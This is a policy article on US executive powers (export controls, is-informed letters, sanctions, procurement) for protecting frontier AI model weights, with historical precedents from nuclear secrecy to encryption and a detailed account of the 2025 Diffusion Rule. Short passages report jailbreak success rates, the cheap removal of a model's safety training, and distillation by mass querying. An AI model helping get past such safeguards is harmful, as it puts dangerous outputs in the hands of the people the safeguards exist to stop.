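# Executive-branch tools for protecting frontier AI model weights and outputs

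## Model weights, model outputs and the powers an executive can use

Executive control of frontier AI models is the use of presidential orders, export rules, licences, sanctions, government contracts and criminal law to stop other parties from stealing, copying or misusing the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The United States first put the weights of some models under export control in January 2025. In June 2026 it required one developer, Anthropic, to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Congress wrote most of the statutes behind these measures for other purposes, and lawyers disagree about how broadly they apply.

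### Weights and outputs

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, using enormous amounts of data, until the model gives useful answers. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, put the storage size of frontier models in the terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) by RAND's estimate.

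That gap in cost makes the file worth stealing. Someone who obtains the weights skips the data collection, the research and the months of computing. They need only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the structure the model had before training. They may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Most users never receive a model's weights. The developer keeps them on servers it controls and offers access through an API. A user's software sends a prompt over the internet, and the servers run the model on it and send back the model's output, which may be text, code or something else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sees no weights, architecture or source code. In a 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said one reason it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API was so that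 the weights and source code would "remain controlled".

A developer that provides a model through an API can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but these measures don't work against someone who has a copy of the weights. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. But an adversary may not need the weights. If a public model will write code for a missile guidance system, a foreign engineer can get that code however well the weights are guarded.

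### How a model's abilities leave its developer

Theft is the most obvious way for model weights to leak. Outsiders can break into the developer's network, and insiders can copy files they can access through their jobs. The weights' large file size helps defenders, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. Commercial use makes defense harder, because a model that serves customers around the clock has to stay online and is hard to isolate. Permanent leaks had already happened by 2024. RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and judged that at least one of the two had been among the best models at the time.

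An insider can also take training techniques and design know-how without taking the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how this knowledge spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but it cannot do the same with what its researchers know. A rival with the know-how still has to pay for its own training run, so this kind of loss is slower than the theft of weights, but it is much harder to prevent.

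Some developers lawfully release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible. Users can also remove a released model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. It also notes that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act later. Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some notable open-weight models are Chinese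 and would remain available for download even if a US rule stopped American developers from releasing weights.

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without access to its weights. Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this by systematically querying its models. The harm comes from the volume of queries, each of which may look innocent.

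The last route is misuse by people with ordinary access to a model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. A Just Security article cites research in which professional testers got past safety defences more than 70 percent of the time. A jailbreak may not be necessary. The same article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information, in at least one category, that would probably count as controlled defence data. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the result is a proof of concept and does not measure how much an adversary would gain.

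### What an executive can do without new legislation

An executive order is a signed, written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Orders generally bind agencies and reach private people only indirectly. For example, Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives agencies tasks and deadlines on AI and cybersecurity but only invites developers to show the government new models before release. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, on taking office on January 20, 2025.

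Richards finds no clear difference in legal effect between a presidential memorandum and an executive order, although an executive order of general application must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a memorandum may not have to. One such memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. It binds those agencies, but a company may decline the help.

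Agencies issue regulations under statutes, and a regulation directly binds everyone it describes, including private companies. For example, the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some model weights under export control. A regulation usually takes longer to write than an order, and it is easier to challenge in court because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, lets courts strike down an agency's actions but not directly review the president's own.

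A licence requirement forbids a transaction until the government approves it. Whether an export needs a licence can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what they will use it for, according to an introductory government brochure reproduced by Steamship Mutual. The exporter is responsible for obtaining the licence, and for a model offered through an API, the exporter would most plausibly be the developer. The requirement can also apply inside the United States, because the rules treat some disclosures to foreign persons there as exports. Whether a model's answer counts as an export is contested.

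Is-informed letters impose a licence requirement on one company at a time. According to the law firm Venable (2024), each letter sets out which items or activities now need a licence and how officials will judge applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The letters are binding on the recipient, usually confidential and quick to issue. The Commerce Department sent some to chip companies in 2022 ahead of its public rule on chip exports to China. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quotes a lawyer who complained that such letters cover items on no public control list and do not treat companies equally. The Fable directive of June 12, 2026, which restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was an is-informed letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew its controls and announced the change in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts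 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

A sanctions listing bars Americans and all US businesses, including AI developers, from dealing with a named foreign person or company. It can cover services as well as goods, and US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. The usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which exempts "informational materials". A company that sued over the Fable directive has argued that this exemption covers Fable, so a sanctions case about model answers would probably face the same argument. The Commerce Department keeps a separate blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

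The government can also set conditions as a customer. These bind only companies that want federal business, but they may lead a large supplier to change how it runs its whole operation. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, a critical survey of federal regulation, lists contracting among the ways executive action increasingly shapes private behaviour without a formal rule. The government can also use procurement to exclude a supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the June letter was part of the same dispute.

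Prosecutors can act without a new rule if Congress has already made the conduct a crime. Order 14409 calls for the Justice Department to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime under three statutes, on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, and is probably the closest fit for an employee who copies a weights file. These laws apply to everyone, but prosecution comes after the loss, and a hacker working for a foreign state may never face trial in an American court.

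Intelligence sharing is non-binding. Agencies tell developers what they know about hostile hackers, or developers tell agencies what they have seen on their own systems. Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a federal store of sensitive details about models would itself attract attackers.

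### Who does what in the US government

The White House sets the direction through orders and memoranda signed by the president. The Office of Management and Budget circulates drafts among the agencies, and the National Cyber Director helps carry out the cybersecurity work.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds most of the binding power over models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), it enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, software and technology (those with both civilian and military uses). BIS issues licences, writes is-informed letters and keeps the Entity List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a parallel system for weapons and defence technical data. A model that wrote out a controlled missile design could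 fall under State's rules even if BIS did not control the model itself.

Treasury administers sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Order 14409 also put Treasury in charge of forming the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Justice Department prosecutes, and its Office of Legal Counsel normally checks draft executive orders for legality.

The Pentagon buys AI, sets conditions for its suppliers and protects its own networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, leads the classified testing used to decide which models are powerful enough in cyber operations to come under Order 14409's voluntary review. The NSA's AI Security Center works with industry to protect advanced AI.

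The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), handles unclassified testing. It is industry's main point of contact for tests of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it also assesses foreign models. It cannot compel a test and relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign.

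The centre's duties are clearer than the reliability of its findings. An Associated Press investigation in November 2026 found that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called the centre tiny and said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

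The table lists each way model weights or outputs could be lost and the executive powers that could plausibly apply to it. Several entries depend on legal interpretations that no court has settled.

| Route of loss | Instruments that could reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | Security conditions in procurement; intelligence sharing; prosecution; sanctions on the thief or its sponsor | Punishment comes after the copy is gone |
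| Theft by insiders | Licence requirement for foreign staff with access to weights; security conditions in procurement; prosecution | Licences do not cover disloyal citizens |
| Lawful release of weights | Regulation or is-informed letter that requires a licence before publication | Nothing recalls published weights, and foreign developers can publish their own |
| Distillation | Entity List or sanctions listing; intelligence sharing; prosecution for fraud; licence requirement for API access | Users can hide who and where they are |
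| Misuse through a jailbreak | Voluntary testing under an executive order; is-informed letter or regulation on API access; prosecution of the user | Testers cannot find every jailbreak, and export law may not cover answers |

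## How governments controlled dangerous knowledge before AI, 1946 to 2018

The US government had restricted technical knowledge for decades before it turned to AI. It used secrecy laws for nuclear weapons and inventions, classification for its own information, and export rules for arms and encryption. Some of these regimes are still in force, but the encryption controls largely collapsed within a decade, once strong encryption software was freely available abroad.

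### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear secrecy began with the scientists themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers from 1940. One unpublished result indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it.

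Congress put nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act restricts a category called Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government removes them.

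The Act applies even to information that no one has marked as secret. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that the government did not have to show a leak or an earlier decision to classify. It had to show only that the information fit the definition and that the person disclosing it had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. On this theory, the Act applies even to someone who works out a bomb design at home from public sources.

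The government tested the theory in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources. The Energy Department obtained a draft, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication in March.

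Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that those papers were historical and that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear data. He also reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

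The magazine's lawyers then pointed out that two government weapons reports had been on open library shelves at Los Alamos for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. At least one contained all three of the design ideas that the government called the essential secret. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the injunction anyway. Judge Warren held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and said that nobody could tell whether foreign agents had read them.

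The government abandoned the case after other publications printed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. No appeals court ruled on the injunction. Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government would almost certainly have lost. The Act remains in force, but its power over a private publisher rests mainly on one district judge's decision.

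The record of nuclear secrecy is hard to judge. Mark and Scher count nine nuclear-armed states and no widely publicised case of a terrorist group or other non-state body with a bomb. Secrecy probably explains only part of this, because a would-be bomb maker also needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private individuals, but only if they apply for a patent. Inventors must normally describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and the patent makes that description public. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that Patent Office staff check applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to defence or other agencies. The last readable version of the list, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators.

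If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts and faces a fine or prison for revealing the invention. In peacetime, each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government issued 356 new orders that year and rescinded 40. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before. In a *Your patent sucks* video, patent attorney Hansen (2026) puts the total at 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

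The mildest type of secrecy order bars export but allows disclosure for legitimate business purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Inventors can claim compensation, but a House committee in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued over an Air Force order settled for $63,000 in 2015.

The system has survived partly because few people challenge it. Most orders apply to inventors who work for the government or under its contracts. Nestor also points to a growing gap, because since 2013 patent law has given inventors more room to publish before they file, and a secrecy order cannot undo that publication. A company that keeps its invention a trade secret instead of filing for a patent avoids the Act entirely.

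### Classified information and cleared contractors

Classification covers far more information than either of these laws. But under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They cannot classify a company's independent research just because it would be useful to an enemy.

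Contractors accept the rules as a condition of the work. A company that wants classified contracts needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Officials vet the company's senior managers and examine its ownership. If foreign investors have too much influence, the company may have to put the classified work under a board of cleared US citizens. The company must then control who sees classified information, store it securely, and report losses and suspicious contacts. Government inspectors check its sites, and a company that fails an inspection can lose its clearance and its classified contracts.

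People who leak can go to prison under the Espionage Act. But Mark and Scher note that officials often settle for administrative penalties, because a public trial could reveal more secrets. Prosecutors also tend to avoid the Atomic Energy Act. When they charged Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 with passing documents to Israel, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, they used espionage law instead.

### Technical data under the arms rules

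The arms export rules apply to private companies whether or not they have a government contract. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president decides what belongs on the US Munitions List, and the State Department licenses exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules also cover technical data, meaning information such as blueprints and repair manuals that is needed to design, build, operate or repair a listed item. General scientific principles taught in universities and information in the public domain are exempt.

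Disclosures inside the United States can break these rules too. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, partly for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. The government can usually see less of what happens inside a laboratory or company, so it depends heavily on firms to report their own violations.

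### Encryption, from munition to consumer product

Encryption software was on the Munitions List too. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the NSA worried that its spread would make foreign communications harder to intercept.

In the 1970s academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA tried to slow the research down. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. According to Diffie and Landau, the agency hoped that an expert committee would recommend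 legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors submit papers voluntarily. (Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography and a critic of the controls.)

Export rules were more effective. An exporter needed a separate licence that named the product and the customer, and getting one could take months. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and selling a strong version at home and a weak one overseas was expensive. Many therefore left strong encryption out of what they sold in both markets, so the export rules also weakened the products that Americans used.

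In 1992 the government agreed to speed up approval for certain products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2^16) times harder to break by trying every key.

By then strong encryption was already spreading without a company to sell it. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, had written an email security program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) with much longer keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year. Before the investigation ended, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book, and the investigation later ended without charges, which Diffie and Landau link to the book. In 1997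 volunteers in Europe scanned lawfully exported printed code for a later version and turned it back into working software.

#### The court cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. Its source code, the human-readable form of the program, filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, and at first said the same of his academic paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995. In 1996, a district judge ruled first that source code was speech and later that the ITAR licensing scheme was unconstitutional, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

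Shortly before the second ruling, President Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) moved export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. An accompanying White House (1996) memorandum cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. Diffie and Landau write that State Department staff moved to Commerce along with the work, so many people expected little to change.

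Bernstein also challenged the new rules. In May 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but a referral had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The majority held that the rules were a prior restraint, a government barrier to speech before publication, and lacked the safeguards that the Constitution requires.

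The victory lasted only until September, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules again, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein (2003) reported in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that the district judge dismissed the case after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules.

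Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. Officials had told him he could export a textbook chapter on paper but might need a licence to export it electronically. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges said national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules.

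#### Why the controls gave way

The government first tried partial concessions. In 1997 and 1998 it let companies export 56-bit encryption products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems for officials to recover keys. It dropped that condition in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. In 1999 a House bill to loosen the export controls cleared five committees, and the administration announced it would change the rules itself.

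The new rules took effect in January 2000. A company selling a widely available "retail" product needed only a one-time government review, and could ship the product if the government did not respond within 30 days. Programmers who published open-source code only had to notify the Commerce Department. Tighter limits remained on many sales to foreign governments and on products for large communications networks. Later that year, the European Union lifted controls on trade among its members and close partners, and the United States followed with a similar exemption.

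The litigation mattered, and *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal blog post, argues that the government eased its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. But even if the government had won in court, it could not have brought back the code that was already overseas. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, cited studies that found hundreds of encryption products designed and built outside the United States. Foreign programmers could also add encryption to American open-source software. The rules had worked when a few identifiable companies sold finished products, but they had little effect on volunteers sharing code across borders.

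### The 2018 export control law

Commerce's legal authority was also weak throughout this dispute. Clinton (1996) noted in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* that the main export control statute had expired in August 1994. For most of the next 24 years, presidents kept the rules in force by renewing a national emergency under IEEPA, the sanctions law.

Congress replaced this arrangement in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which has no expiry date. Section 1758 requires agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hurt American research, and whether controls would stop its spread. The old munitions rules did not require agencies to consider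 whether a control would work. Agencies must also invite public comment. For each technology identified, Commerce must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. This makes export rules harder to challenge than most regulations, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

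| Regime | What it controls | Who must comply | How breaches come to light | What preserved or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons and nuclear material data | Everyone, including private authors | Review before publication; tips; published articles | Still in force; no appeals court ruled on the *Progressive* injunction |
| Patent secrecy orders | Inventions in patent applications | Applicants and others who know of the order | Publications; foreign patent filings | Yearly renewals and few court challenges |
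| Classification and facility clearance | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Officials, cleared staff and contractors | Inspections; mandatory reports; counterintelligence | Contractors' consent and need for government work |
| ITAR technical data | Information needed to make or use listed arms | Exporters and anyone sharing data with foreign persons | Self-reporting; border checks; investigations | Permanent statute; exemption for public information |
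| Encryption controls before 2000 | Encryption products and electronic source code | Software companies, researchers and hobbyists | Licence applications; internet postings | Largely ended by foreign supply, industry pressure and lawsuits |
| Dual-use controls under ECRA | Listed civilian technology with military uses | Exporters, and foreign parties handling controlled items | Self-reporting; checks on buyers; tips | Permanent statute since 2018 |

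### How well the precedents fit model weights

Like nuclear secrets, closed model weights are extremely valuable and held by few organisations. They are easier to protect in one respect, because nobody can reconstruct a particular set of weights from public sources the way Morland pieced together the principles of the hydrogen bomb. A publisher also could not print them as MIT Press printed PGP, because a terabyte would fill hundreds of millions of pages.

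Model weights differ from nuclear secrets in what a thief can do with a stolen copy. A bomb design is of limited use without nuclear material and an industry to process it, while stolen weights are already a finished product. Chip controls may limit a thief's access to the computing power needed to run them, but chips are much more common than plutonium.

Weights are more like encryption software in how they spread and what people use them for. Every copy is perfect, and most uses are civilian. Foreign developers can also train competing models, just as foreign programmers wrote their own encryption. The legal precedents are less clear. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether free-speech protection covers object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Mark and Scher, who compare weights to object code, misread the decision as denying it that protection.

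Commercial pressures could also be quite different for AI. An encryption company had to ship its software to sell it, so it lost customers because of export controls. A developer that sells API access can serve foreign customers without sending them the weights, so it would have less reason to fight a rule that covered only weights. Companies that release open-weight models would be in much the same position as the encryption companies, as would any developer whose API came under export control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, points out that officials designed export powers for separate transfers of an identifiable item, so these powers are poorly suited to a constantly available service.

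## Reporting duties and the first export control on weights, 2023 to 2025

The first federal measure aimed at frontier model weights was a reporting requirement. In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to find out which companies were training the most powerful models, who held the weights and how they protected them. An export control on weights followed in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the export control.

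### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden needed statutory authority to require information from private companies, and he used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry toward defence needs. It also lets officials demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

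The order required companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models to report on their training activities and on how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and the results of safety tests. The order did not set a minimum level of security, so a developer with poor defences could comply by describing them accurately.

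The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce chose a better definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, but real training runs take longer because they use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity.

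The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel reports. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation requiring companies to report each quarter whether they had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report.

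Critics objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act for wartime production and supply shortages, and that using it for continuing supervision of a commercial technology went too far. No court settled the point. BIS had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and never issued a final version. In another order three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

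### Identity checks for cloud customers

Foreign developers can train models on American computers by renting them from cloud companies instead of buying them. Foreign hackers had also been renting American servers to launch attacks, so on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered Commerce to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. He issued the order under IEEPA, the sanctions law.

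Biden's 2023 order extended this plan to AI. Providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce proposed a regulation covering both duties in January 2024. Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme, collect details such as customers' names, addresses, payment sources and internet addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same.

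This regulation was also still a proposal when Biden left office. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but Trump's 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce still had the authority to finish the rule requiring identity checks. The checks would have made it harder to rent computing power anonymously, though a determined laboratory could probably still have used a front company in a friendly country.

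### What the Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025 as an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and until January 15, 2026 to meet some of its security conditions. Much of the rule dealt with advanced chips. For models, it added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that BIS controls.

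The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Parameters meant any value learned during training, i.e. the weights. The operation count included pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

#### How the threshold worked

Developers often estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

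operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The computers perform about two operations per parameter to run each token through the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is just under the threshold. With 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, just over it. The two models would probably perform almost identically, but only the second would need a licence for export. Any sharp threshold has this problem, and a developer close to it could stop training slightly early to stay below it.

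Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same formula, the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

#### The exemption for open weights

In its official summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) limited the new control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A developer could still publish its model's weights, however much computing power it had used in training. A company could therefore lawfully release a model's weights to everyone but might not get permission to send the same weights privately to one customer in India.

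BIS also allowed the threshold to rise as open-weight models improved. A note in the regulation, which AGORA's database of AI policy documents reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), explains how. BIS would identify the most advanced open-weight model using widely used benchmarks, then determine how many operations it takes to train a model that capable. It would not control closed models trained with fewer operations. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model qualified.

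The adjustment would not work if an efficient developer published an excellent model trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations. Matching that model would take fewer operations than the original threshold, so the exemption would not help anyone. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence, even if the published model was better.

#### Models trained abroad

US export rules do not normally apply to what a foreign company makes in its own country. Foreign direct product rules extend them to certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. The Diffusion Rule did the same for model weights. If a company trained a model above the threshold in a foreign data centre, the weights were subject to US export rules if the centre or a major component of it was advanced computing equipment subject to those rules.

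The control could also apply to weights trained on foreign-made equipment, because another part of the regulation covered advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology or software, wherever they were going. For example, a French company that trained a sufficiently large model in Paris on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. It would have needed the licence even if it first fine-tuned the model or compressed it by storing the weights less precisely.

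This was a very broad claim of authority, and BIS would probably have had trouble enforcing it. Chips pass through factories and customs offices, but a foreign company can send weights over a private network, and American officials may never find out.

#### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country, but the exceptions depended heavily on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS favoured companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Canada, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe. The table compares these rules with those for the most powerful data-centre chips.

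| Headquarters of the recipient (or its parent company) | Controlled weights | Most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States or one of the 18 listed partners | No licence needed if the storage site met the security conditions and was outside China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | No licence needed for use in the listed countries, with a one-time certification from each buyer |
| Most other countries | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse | Licence needed for larger purchases; BIS would normally approve until the country reached its cap |
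| China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse |

BIS was therefore stricter about weights than about chips. A Polish or Indian company could buy a limited number of advanced chips, but if it applied for controlled weights, it faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

BIS did not require a licence to give foreign citizens access to weights if they were permanent, regular employees of companies from the listed countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory, for example, could work with its weights without a licence. This exemption spared laboratories from seeking licences for many of their researchers, but it also meant the rule did little to prevent theft by insiders.

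The rule controlled model weights but did not control outputs, and it also did not stop foreign customers from using American models over the internet. The conditions for approved data-centre operators in AGORA's text expressly allowed them to offer API access. BIS would restrict that access only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

#### Warning signs for cloud providers

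BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not itself an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS therefore focused on what the customer might do with the finished model.

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter look more closely at a customer. The Diffusion Rule added one for cloud providers that helped a company from outside the listed countries train a model above the threshold. Because the customer could easily send the finished weights abroad, the provider might aid an illegal export. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

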